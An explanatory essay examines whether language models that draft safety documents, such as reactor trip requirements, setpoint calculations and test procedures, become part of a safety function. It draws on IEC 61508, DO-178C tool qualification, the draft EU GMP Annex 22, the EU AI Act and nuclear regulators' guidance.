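# When an AI that only drafts text becomes part of a safety function

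## Safety functions and the documents they depend on

A safety function is an action that a system must carry out to reach or keep a safe state. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railways and radiotherapy machines have safety functions, and machinery carries out many of them automatically. But people decide beforehand what the machinery should do and when, and record those decisions in hazard analyses, requirements, test procedures, operating procedures and safety analysis reports. A safety document is a text that a safety function depends on in this way. Language models, the kind of AI that writes text, can now draft such documents for engineers to edit and approve. It is an open question whether a model that only drafts text stays outside the safety function, and the answer depends on how safety functions fail.

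### A shutdown on high pressure

A pressurised-water reactor keeps the water around its core under high pressure so that it stays liquid. Too much pressure could burst the pipes and vessels that hold it. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives figures for one family of these plants. Normal pressure is 2235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). When pressure rises, the control system turns down the heaters and then sprays in cooler water through valves that begin to open at 2260 psig and are fully open at 2310 psig. Relief valves open at 2335 psig.

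All of that is ordinary control. A separate protection system automatically shuts down, or "trips", the reactor when at least two of four pressure transmitters read above 2385 psig. The operators cannot block this trip. If it fails, or if the pressure keeps rising anyway, three spring-loaded safety valves open.

The trip is the safety function. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004), the general international standard for safety-related systems, separates what a safety function does from how likely it is to work when needed. The trip must shut down the reactor above 2385 psig, and there is a limit on how often it may fail to do so. The standard grades this reliability on four safety integrity levels, with stricter engineering at each. It defines the safety-related system as including everything needed to perform the function, from sensor through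 control logic to final actuator, along with any critical action by an operator. Documents are not on that list, but they can contribute to failures.

### Worn parts and built-in mistakes

Random hardware failures occur unpredictably, as when a transmitter drifts, corrodes or loses its signal. In *IEC 61508*, a talk for the 61508 Association, EL-Sayed (2024) limits the term to failures with physical causes and contrasts them with systematic faults, which are mistakes that people build into a system at some stage of its life. The talk's examples of systematic faults include unclear safety requirements, design errors, incorrect test procedures, ambiguous operating manuals and software tools that nobody has good reason to trust.

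The difference matters because spare parts protect against only one of the two. Suppose each of the four transmitters has a 1% chance of being dead when the pressure rises, independently of the others. The trip needs two good readings, so it fails only if three or four transmitters are dead together, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million. Now suppose an engineer has entered the same wrong limit in all four channels. Even when every transmitter works, every channel compares its reading with the wrong number, so the trip comes late every time, and adding a fifth channel with the same limit would not help.

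*Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), prescribes different defences against random and systematic failures. The defences against random failures are reliable parts, redundancy and regular testing. Those against systematic failures are diverse equipment and a managed process that runs from hazard evaluation through specification and design to maintenance and modification. Much of that process consists of writing and checking documents.

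*Out of control* (HSE, 2003) analyses control-system incidents, and a trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, breaks down 34 of them by primary cause. Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44%, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. These shares are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens across industry, because the sample is small, the analysis dates from 1995, and HSE used the incidents to teach that such defects are preventable. They are still a reason to treat specification as part of the engineering rather than as clerical work that precedes it.

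### One wrong sentence

The pressure trip depends on a series of documents to become a working shutdown, and a single sentence in any of them can defeat the trip.

Engineers start with the hazard analysis, which determines whether the plant needs a safety function. They ask what could raise the pressure, such as a turbine that suddenly stops drawing heat while the reactor keeps producing it. If the analysis contains the false sentence "the relief valves can handle the worst loss of load, so no trip is required", nobody specifies, installs or tests a trip. The later documents are consistent with each other, but the plant has no shutdown on high pressure. A narrower omission can also be dangerous. IEC's list of sources of dangerous failure includes requirements that leave out a safety function for some mode of operation. For example, a trip might exist at full power but be missing during start-up.

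The next document is the requirement, which states what the trip must do. The correct text says that the reactor shuts down when "at least two" of four transmitters read high. If the text says "all" instead of "at least two", it still reads like a sensible precaution against false alarms, but one dead transmitter is enough to prevent the shutdown. On the same 1% assumption, the chance of failure rises from about 4 in a million to 1 − 0.99⁴, or nearly 4 in a hundred, which is roughly ten thousand times higher.

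The setpoint is the number at which the trip acts, and choosing it takes a calculation. NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* distinguishes three values. The safety limit is the one the plant must not exceed. The analytic limit is the value at which the safety analysis has the protective action begin, early enough to keep the plant within the safety limit. The trip setpoint is more cautious again, to leave room for instrument error:

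trip setpoint = analytic limit − allowance for instrument error (for a trip on high pressure)

A reviewer would probably notice 2835 typed for 2385, but an error in the allowance is harder to see. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) considers a transmitter whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, in a plant that recalibrates every 24 months, so there are four drift periods between calibrations. Adding the four drifts gives 1%, while combining them by the square root of the sum of their squares gives √4 × 0.25%, or 0.5%. The second method suits drifts that are independent from one period to the next, since some will cancel. If this transmitter drifts steadily in one direction, and the document says "successive drifts are independent", the allowance will be half what it should be. For an instrument with a range of 800 psi, that makes the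 allowance 4 psi too small, which may be harmless alone but may not be if other allowances are also too small.

Technicians then test the trip by following a procedure that specifies what signal to feed in and what response counts as a pass. If the pass mark is wrong, a faulty trip can pass. NRC reports that when US plants set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints, they found calibration procedures that conflicted with the engineering calculations, partly because of errors in defining the acceptance criteria. A test can also leave a working trip disabled. If the procedure omits the step for reopening the valve between the reactor and the transmitter, technicians may leave it closed, and a trip that has just passed its test can no longer sense the pressure. HSE wants proof-test procedures to set out how staff return the sensors to service and how they verify that they have done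 it.

A petrol tank at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, had an independent switch meant to shut the inlet valves if the tank overfilled. A padlock held the switch's test lever in its working position. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's major-hazard regulators, the supplier never told the installer or the site operator that the switch needed the padlock to work. The installer's staff apparently took it for an anti-tamper device and left it off, and the lever stayed unsecured after periodic tests. On 11 December 2005 the tank's ordinary gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. A clear instruction about the padlock would have dealt with the fault that left the shutdown inoperable, but not with the bad design, poor maintenance and overstretched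 staff that the regulators also found.

An operating procedure has less power over the reactor trip, since the operators cannot block it, but it can govern how long the plant runs with transmitters out of service. If it allows two to be out of service at once, the trip needs both of the remaining two to work, and on the 1% assumption it fails about 2 times in a hundred. The procedure also covers what operators should do if the automatic trip does not come. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator will typically fail to take the correct action once in ten demands. It allows one in a hundred where the instructions, training and alarms are exceptionally good, so an unclear instruction makes the operators less reliable when the automatic trip has already failed.

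The last document is the safety analysis report, in which the operator argues to the regulator that the plant is safe. A false sentence in the report has no immediate effect on the plant, but it can cause harm later, when engineers rely on the report to decide whether they may change the plant. If it overstates the margin between the trip and the safety limit, they can approve a change that uses up margin the plant does not have. Omissions are also hard to spot. The report for STP 3 and 4, two reactors proposed in Texas, lists the conditions that trigger a shutdown, and the entry for high radiation in the main steam line is marked "Not Used". That deletion was deliberate, but the page would look just as orderly if a drafter had dropped the entry for high pressure by accident.

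### How a language model drafts from sources

A drafting AI is a language model that writes text for a person to edit and approve. It cannot act on equipment or issue the text itself. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next token, then selects one of the likely ones. Those probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of writing. Further training makes true statements more likely, and current models can search for sources and check their own drafts. However, they still write by choosing plausible next tokens, and a wrong setpoint can be as plausible as the right one.

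A model's training text covers many reactors but may include nothing about the plant in question, so developers add retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the plant's own records and gives them to the model before it writes. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara describe such a system from Idaho National Laboratory, which they tried on the safety analysis report of a small university reactor. The software splits about 140 documents into passages at their headings and tags each passage with its source and page. For every section of the report, it runs one search for matching keywords and another for similar meaning. The second search converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on related subjects get similar lists. The software merges the two rankings and passes only the top results to the model, with instructions to cite a passage for every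 factual claim and to insert a marker wherever evidence is missing.

The search can introduce errors before the model starts writing. For the pressure trip, it might return a superseded calculation with an old setpoint, or general guidance written for another type of reactor. In the Idaho trial, guidance for another type of reactor led to a draft with the wrong fuel in it. The rule for merging search results can also rank a useful passage too low. Each passage scores 1.0/(61 + its rank by meaning) + 1.5/(61 + its rank by keyword), where the top rank counts as zero. A passage that comes first by keyword but does not appear in the search by meaning scores 0.025, while one that comes tenth in both scores 0.036. A table of setpoints with the right numbers but little prose could therefore rank below several pages of general description.

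The model writes in the same assured technical register whether or not the passages it receives are right, because its fluency comes from training. Mandelli and colleagues warn that a model can produce plausible but incorrect content, parameter values found nowhere in the evidence, and descriptions of systems the reactor does not have. They also warn that it can omit required topics without any indication. One cause of omission is lack of room. For one section of the Idaho report, the retrieved material nearly filled the 32,768 tokens the model could take in, the run aborted, and the researchers cut the selection from sixteen passages to four. Many newer models accept far more text, which eases the problem, but a person or a program still has to choose what goes in.

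Software can partly check the result. The Idaho system compares each drafted sentence with the retrieved passages and flags it for a person if the closest match in meaning falls below a threshold. This kind of check is better at catching a stray topic than a wrong digit, because "trips above 2385 psig" and "trips above 2835 psig" are about the same thing and would probably get similar scores. Mandelli and colleagues aim to make gaps and doubtful sentences visible to human reviewers, and do not claim that their safeguards prevent unsupported text.

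In 2004, IEC's examples of safety-related systems included emergency shutdowns, railway signals and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". A drafting AI might still seem to lie outside the safety function, because a qualified person reviews its drafts before they affect the plant, and the AI itself operates no equipment and signs nothing. Can safety depend on software that only proposes the wording of a requirement or a test procedure?

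## The rule that keeps AI out of high-consequence decisions

Regulators have mostly focused on what the AI decides. Where a wrong decision would have serious consequences, they exclude AI or make its use very hard to justify. They let it draft and do other preparatory work as long as a qualified person approves the result. Several versions of this rule, called exclusion by consequence, draw the line in different places, so whether AI may draft a specification or test procedure depends on the wording.

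### Medicines and "direct impact"

Drug makers in Europe follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a body of rules with annexes on specific subjects. In July 2025 European inspectors published a draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, written with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates. It covers AI models in "critical applications with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". In those applications it allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually do not meet the second condition, and the draft explicitly bars them from critical applications. It allows them in other applications if adequately qualified and trained people are responsible for making sure the output suits its intended use.

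Whether the rule applies depends on what "direct impact" means. A model that inspects products and accepts or rejects them clearly has direct impact, because its mistake can let a bad product through. But a language model might instead draft the specification that inspectors judge the product against. If the draft sets the limit for an impurity too high and nobody notices, every batch with too much of it can pass, even though the model did not inspect the product and a person approved its text. A manufacturer who takes "direct" to mean "with nobody in between" will class almost all drafting as non-critical. Another might class the same task as critical because a specification governs what the factory makes. The glossary explains terms such as overfitting but does not define "direct impact", whereas IEC 61508 classifies software tools partly by whether they can contribute "directly or indirectly"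 to the safety-related system's code.

Companies already use AI for documents of this kind. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA treated this as a failure of human review, citing the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents.

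Annex 22 is more demanding about review for the models it covers. If a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. It should also keep records, and for critical processes it may have to review or test every output by a set procedure. For language models in non-critical work, the draft annex requires only that qualified people take responsibility and says its other principles "may be considered where applicable", so it prescribes no method for checking text that an AI drafts.

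The draft may still change. After a public consultation in 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reconsider the prohibition on generative AI. According to its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts how reliably "guardrails" (controls placed around a model) can prevent or detect fabricated data, and how much human oversight would still be necessary. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Drapeau found no final text as of 11 August, though the inspectors planned to deliver one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), a trade newsletter of 17 November, still called it a draft.

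### Purpose and preparation in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can enter that class as a "safety component", a term that legislators redefined in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or endangers health, safety or property if it fails. A component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks. This is looser than the engineering concept of a safety function, which requires a specific action.

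The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer count. But under the next paragraph of the law, an AI system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A drafting AI would rarely meet the test of purpose, because its provider sells it to save engineers time. It could more plausibly meet the test of failure, because one wrong word in a trip requirement can leave a reactor without its shutdown. But the definition covers only components, and software that stays in the engineering office is probably not a component of the reactor or machine whose documents it drafts. The product route into the high-risk class is also limited to products that fall under certain EU laws and need a third-party assessment. Most drafting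 AI would therefore fall outside the high-risk class because of where it is used, however serious the effects of its errors might be.

A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. One of the four kinds of task that can qualify is "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to a listed use. This comes close to writing exclusion by consequence into law, since it distinguishes preparing for an assessment from making one.

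The 2026 amendment left that exemption in place. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a provider relying on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database, and that national authorities can ask for the reasoning. The main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

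### Two nuclear documents

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how far the AI acts on its own. The regulators describe the paper as neither a requirement nor guidance. Where a failure would matter little and people make the decisions, they see room for flexibility. Where a failure would be serious and nobody could check the output in time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failure. They add that for some uses, the consequences may be so serious that an operator would struggle to justify using AI at all.

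When an AI drafts a requirement for a reactor trip, an error could lead to a serious failure, but there is time to check the draft before anyone acts on it. The regulators place AI that helps design or maintain safety systems in this category. They do not treat the presence of a person as sufficient. Because an undetected error could significantly affect safety, they say "a robust verification process is required for any outputs". Annex 22 sets no such condition for a language model in work it regards as non-critical.

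The paper also gives an example of indirect harm. An AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and identifies work that the operator could cut. Although the turbine is not a safety system, less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, which in turn trip the reactor and put extra demand on its protection systems. The regulators suggest classifying an AI tool by asking whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. They warn that people may come to trust a system that usually works so much that human verification is "effectively bypassed".

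One of the three regulators, the NRC, has since described its own use of AI in much lighter terms. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by the NRC's chief AI officer, Flanders, lists "generating first draft documents" under "Increasing Productivity", next to summarising meeting transcripts and prioritising emails. These are tasks for the agency's staff, not permissions for the companies it regulates. The entry does not distinguish a first draft of a travel report from a first draft of a safety evaluation. The line comes from a slide and should not be read as a considered safety classification, but it shows how easily drafting is treated as office work when a list names activities without saying what the documents are for.

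### The argument in four premises

None of these documents sets out a complete argument for leaving drafting AI without safety assurance. What they assume can be put together as follows:

1. A system does harm only through the decisions or actions it controls.
2. A drafting AI controls no decisions or actions.
3. A qualified person reviews each draft and can reject it.
4. That review catches serious errors at least as well as it would without AI.

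Therefore drafting needs no safety assurance, however grave the consequences of an error in the document.

The first premise depends on what counts as a cause. If a model drafts a wrong setpoint, an engineer approves it, and the system trips late as a result, a defender of the premise would attribute the late trip to the approval. Someone who rejects the premise would say the model contributed too, because the wrong number came from its draft. The second premise looks true by the definition of a drafting AI, but becomes debatable if "decision" includes choosing which hazards to list or which of two conflicting calculations to follow. A model makes choices like these whenever it writes, and the reviewer may never learn that there was an alternative.

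Whether the third premise holds depends on the workplace, and it did not hold in any useful sense at the manufacturer that received the FDA's letter. The fourth premise compares two kinds of review, so only evidence on how well people find errors in drafts can settle it.

In practice, the rule rests mostly on review. If the first two premises were enough, a system that controls nothing could do no harm even if nobody read its drafts, and the other two premises would be unnecessary. But Annex 22 requires a responsible person and the nuclear regulators require verification, evidently because errors in a draft can matter.

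Review as good as before is still not quite enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 documents drafted by people contain 10 serious errors and reviewers catch 90% of them:

errors that remain = errors in the drafts × (1 − share caught) = 10 × 0.1 = 1

If an AI's drafts contain 20 serious errors and reviewers still catch 90% of them, two remain, even though the fourth premise is true. If the drafts contain only four and reviewers catch 80%, 0.8 remain, which is an improvement even though the premise is false. The argument must therefore also assume that the AI makes no more serious errors than the people it replaces, or that review improves enough to make up for the additional errors.

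The words "however grave the consequences" also depend on a comparison with current practice. A document that could disable a reactor trip should have fewer errors than one that could delay a delivery, but none of the four premises measures severity. A defender can answer that reviewers already take more care when the stakes are higher, so if the present standard is acceptable for a reactor trip, a process that leaves no more errors is acceptable too.

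### What speaks for the rule

To apply exclusion by consequence, a manager asks who makes the decision and doesn't have to measure anything about the model. This is an advantage because the measurements are hard to get. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. Drapeau finds several controls in Annex 22 that a drug maker could hardly apply to a language model bought from a vendor. The company cannot show that its test documents were absent from the model's training data. The model's word probabilities cannot serve as reliable confidence scores, and the vendor may change the model on its own schedule. Demanding full assurance of the model before it drafts anything could amount to a ban or produce paperwork that proves little. Under exclusion by consequence, the company instead puts its effort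 into reviewers, whom it can train and observe.

The rule also adds little work. Safety-critical companies already review their hazard analyses and test procedures, so an AI draft can go to the same engineer and through the same approval as any other draft. A new version of the model does not have to trigger a new round of testing. This makes it practical for companies to use AI on documents that would benefit from it.

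Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gives an example of such a benefit from model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep requirements and designs in a structured computer model of the system. Ji gave a language model a sample braking requirement from the specification of a widely used modelling language. The requirement had a vehicle stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. When asked why the distance was 10 metres, the language model answered that the record contained no justification and that stopping so quickly would take about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, more than tyres can deliver on any surface. When asked to write a further requirement for the brakes, it calculated the necessary deceleration and found that no brake system could achieve it. A rule that kept AI away from requirements altogether would give up this help. Ji cautions, however,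 that the reasoning came from the language model's training and not from the engineering record, so another tool or prompt might give a different answer, with nothing in the record to decide between them.

The rule's defenders care most about accountability. Ji describes the language model as an authoring and query assistant, while a named person makes every assertion that enters the record. Industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. Ji concludes that "the accountability structure of existing safety frameworks is undisturbed". Drapeau similarly argues that in the drug industry, people and software can share the work but only a person can sign for it.

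Ji's defence requires that engineers can tell AI-assisted entries from human ones, that each entry is marked as a proposal, and that it goes through a defined review before joining the authoritative record. Ji also argues that current engineering methods lack rules of this kind and calls on the profession to develop them. So the defence applies to a practice that engineers still largely have to build, and it relies on verification. If someone signed a document that nobody had checked, responsibility would stay where it was and any error would remain in the document.

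### Too strict, according to industry

Drug makers who replied to the Annex 22 consultation objected mainly to the ban on critical uses. Brendan Cuddy of EMA reported their views in an April 2026 conference talk, summarised by Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. Many opposed a categorical ban on a technology such as language models and preferred a risk-based approach that would consider how critical the task is, what the model is for, and what controls and oversight surround it.

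Drapeau argues that variable output does not in itself disqualify a system, since drug makers already validate tests that use living cells, whose results vary. A company needs evidence that performance stays within known bounds for a particular task. Using a model to find and summarise old investigations of manufacturing faults requires different evidence from using one to name the root cause of a new fault, even if the software and records are the same. Drapeau would therefore qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. The company would test whether that person can, for example, spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

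A ban can also reduce safety if the people who keep doing the work make more mistakes than the AI would. Models allowed under Annex 22 should perform at least as well as the process they replace, but a language model is barred from critical work even if it would meet that standard. Comparing a model with staff would be difficult anyway because, as Drapeau notes, most organisations have never measured how often their own people make mistakes.

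A risk-based rule would lose some of the clarity that makes exclusion by consequence attractive, and companies would have to defend their judgements case by case. If inspectors asked about criticality and controls for every use of a language model, some uses that are now excluded would be allowed. But inspectors could also demand more than a responsible person's approval for a specification that a model drafted.

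### Too loose, according to AI Now

Two safety engineers, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), raise the opposite objection. Their report *Fission for Algorithms*, for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, examines plans to have language models write the documents that nuclear operators submit for a licence. The companies behind these plans rely on the usual safeguard of human review. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft, has said that its engineers will get drafts "ready for review and refinement". Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that generative AI is unfit for this purpose even when a person reviews its drafts.

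They argue that a small mistake in a licensing document can have cascading effects, and that a language model can produce text that looks compliant but misstates a dose limit or leaves something out. Even expert reviewers would struggle to find such faults, they say, because people tend to trust a machine's output over other information. They expect a review careful enough to counter this tendency to take longer than writing the document without AI. They also cite a 2025 review by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman, who found no adequate evidence that language models can generate the arguments in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). Graydon and Lehman warned that automation changes what the human does and might set that person up to fail.

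Some of this evidence is dated. To show that models are inaccurate, Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions. To show that AI may not save time, they cite a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Neither result is much evidence of how a current model would perform when working from a plant's own records. The worry about review does not depend on these results, because reviewers have less reason to look closely when a model rarely errs.

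Their other objection would hold even if every sentence in the draft were true. They argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Writing the documents serves that purpose because it makes engineers look for hazards and weigh one design against another. Britain's nuclear regulator expects operators to demonstrate this understanding. An engineer who approves a correct paragraph about a pressure trip, without having worked out which event sets its limit, may not know why the trip acts where it does, and may later agree to a plant change that the paragraph did not cover. The four premises do not answer this objection, because they deal only with harmful decisions and errors in the text.

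A defender of AI drafting can reply that engineers have long approved documents written by colleagues and contractors, and that checking a calculation properly can teach as much as writing it out. Ji observes that engineers often reconstruct the reasons for a design when certification approaches instead of recording them as they decide, so documents written by people do not guarantee understanding either. Guerra and Khlaaf argue from the purpose of licensing but do not measure what engineers lose when a model writes the first draft. That loss may depend largely on how a company divides the work. If its engineers do the analysis and the model only puts their conclusions into the required format, they should keep most of their understanding. The Lloyd's Register plan appears to go further, since it has AI analyse past licensing documents to help produce new ones.

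## How tool qualification decides which tools need assurance

Safety engineers relied on software that controls nothing in a plant long before language models could draft documents. Programmers write the logic of a reactor trip or a car's brakes as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor runs. A code generator writes the source code from engineers' diagrams. A coverage tool records which parts of a program the tests have run, so engineers can see what they have not yet tested. These tools run on office computers, often years before the finished system operates. Tool qualification is the process of showing that engineers can rely on such a tool where nothing else fully checks its output.

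### A correct program and a faulty compiler

Suppose the programmers of a digital pressure trip correctly write that the reactor shuts down when the number of high readings is "greater than or equal to 2". The compiler has a fault in its optimiser, the part that rearranges code to make it run faster, and the instructions it produces mean "greater than 2". The trip now needs three working transmitters out of four. If each transmitter has a 1% chance of being dead, the chance that the trip fails is

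6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in ten thousand, compared with about 4 in a million for the correct trip. The compiler has made failure roughly 150 times more likely. Every processor that runs the program has the same fault, and a reviewer who reads the source code will find nothing wrong with it.

This invented case is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the argument for exclusion by consequence, that a system does harm only through the decisions or actions it controls. The compiler did not decide when the reactor should shut down, it controls no equipment, and nobody needs to install it at the plant.

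Demanding proof of reliability for every program on an engineer's computer would be impractical, so the standards for aviation, general industry and cars each have their own way of deciding which tools need that proof.

### Aviation starts from the check that a tool replaces

The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017), and Europe's regulator has a matching document. Software gets a level according to the worst failure it could contribute to, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). At each level, developers must meet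 a set of objectives, such as showing that the source code agrees with the design.

A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the required processes and nobody verifies its output. Drone makers complained that this would limit their choice of tools and hold back innovation. The reply came from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), which is an explanation and not official guidance. It breaks the decision into four steps:

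1. If the team does not use the tool to show that it has met an objective, the tool needs no qualification.
2. If the tool could introduce an error, it needs no qualification as long as the team verifies its output independently of the tool. The outputs listed are requirements, architecture, source code, executable code and certain data files.
3. If the tool cannot introduce an error but could fail to detect one, it needs no qualification as long as the team independently verifies its output and also confirms the activity that the tool took over.
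4. In all other cases the tool needs qualification.

Step 3 includes the extra condition because reading a checking tool's report, however carefully, may not reveal whether the tool checked the right places. The report may contain only the words "no faults found".

If a tool needs qualification, DO-178C uses three criteria to decide how much. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) summarises them. Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, because such a tool could insert an error. Criterion 3 applies to an ordinary checking tool, which could miss an error. Criterion 2 applies to a checking tool whose results the team also uses to justify dropping or reducing another process.

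Whether a tool comes under criterion 2 or 3 depends on what the team claims from its result, so the same software can come under either. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) gives an example of criterion 3, in which a program checks source code against a coding standard and the team claims only that the code follows the standard. If an analyser finds no possible divisions by zero, and the team therefore cancels some tests that might have exposed the same problem, that would come under criterion 2. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, which Pothon calls filters, and the team has removed one because of the tool's result.

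The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and the team drops another process | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

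A companion standard, DO-330, lists the objectives for each level, 76 for a TQL-1 tool and only 14 for a TQL-5 tool. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are TQL-5, where the tool is a black box and the team needs no evidence of how it was developed. Users write down what they need the tool to do, then check that it does so in the environment where they will run it. At TQL-4, the requirements must describe everything the tool can do and give some detail about its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. If a vendor cannot supply that material, Pothon notes, the team can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the additional claim. In the division-by-zero example, the team would have to restore the cancelled tests.

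The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a code generator for Level A software, used where nobody reviews the generated source code against the diagrams. Qualifying it means meeting 76 objectives. If the team verifies the code after it is generated, the same generator on the same aircraft needs no qualification.

That exemption leaves the team with more testing to do. With a qualified generator, the team may be able to claim credit for some of the low-level testing. With an unqualified one, Pothon explains, it gets credit only for the checks it has made on the source code and must still do all the testing.

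Some teams also want to automate the verification. Pothon describes a set-up in which a second generator writes its own version of the code from the same diagrams and a checking program compares the two versions. The first generator then needs no qualification. The second generator and the checker, treated as one tool, need only TQL-5, because their output does not go into the aircraft and their worst possible failure is a missed error. At Level A, this reduces the number of qualification objectives from 76 to 14.

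The saving depends on the two generators not making the same mistake. They should come from different developers or use different methods, and they cannot share code libraries. Some properties, such as the program's worst-case running time, still need a separate check. Pothon's analysis is also a personal view. Members of the Forum for Aeronautical Software disagreed about dissimilar tools and withdrew the proposal for a paper on them.

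DO-330 applies the same test to the tools that build and check other tools, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains. If a tool could insert an error into another tool and nobody verifies its output, it needs the same qualification level as the tool it helps to build. If it could only miss an error, TQL-5 is enough. The chain ends at TQL-5, because a tool at that level needs no evidence about the tools used to build or check it.

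### Why aircraft makers can use an ordinary compiler

A compiler's output goes straight into the aircraft, so the compiler would meet criterion 1 if nobody verified what it produced. In practice developers test the compiled program, so they usually don't qualify the compiler. Drone makers had feared that they would have to buy expensive certified compilers. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019) says that DO-178C doesn't require this, and that many teams have used compilers such as GCC, which is free, on Level A software.

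This acceptance covers only the one product for which the team has met all the verification objectives. If the team changes the compiler's version or settings, the earlier tests may no longer count. Some compilers add instructions that don't correspond to any line of the source code, and at Level A the team has to verify those too. Any library code that comes with the compiler and ends up in the aircraft has to meet the same objectives as the rest of the software.

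How well testing protects against compiler errors also depends on the tests. In the reactor example, tests with three or four high readings would pass, because both numbers are greater than two. Only a test with exactly two high readings would show that the compiled program differs from what the programmers wrote.

### General industry sorts tools into classes

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. It divides "off-line support tools", meaning those that run during development and not in the finished system, into three classes. EL-Sayed sets out the definitions with the standard's own examples:

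| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that can directly or indirectly contribute to the executable code or its data | A text editor; a requirements or design support tool that does not generate code; a configuration control tool |
| T2 | Supports testing or verification, so an error in the tool can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one in the executable software | A test harness generator; a coverage measurement tool; a static analysis tool |
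| T3 | Produces something that can directly or indirectly contribute to the executable code | An optimising compiler |

For a T3 tool, the developers need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and they record how they validated it. They have to requalify each new version of an off-line tool. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), an assessors' guide from The 61508 Association, says that a compiler should have a certified validation against a recognised standard, or that someone should assess whether it is fit for purpose, to the extent that the safety integrity level requires. A compiler stays in its class even if the developers test the compiled program, so IEC 61508 is stricter here than DO-178C.

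T1 tools, by contrast, need no qualification. The words "directly or indirectly" suggest that this class should be small, but the examples make it large. Source code typed into a text editor certainly contributes to the executable code, so the editor can be a T1 tool only if we assume that it stores exactly what the programmer typed. That assumption does not hold for a language model.

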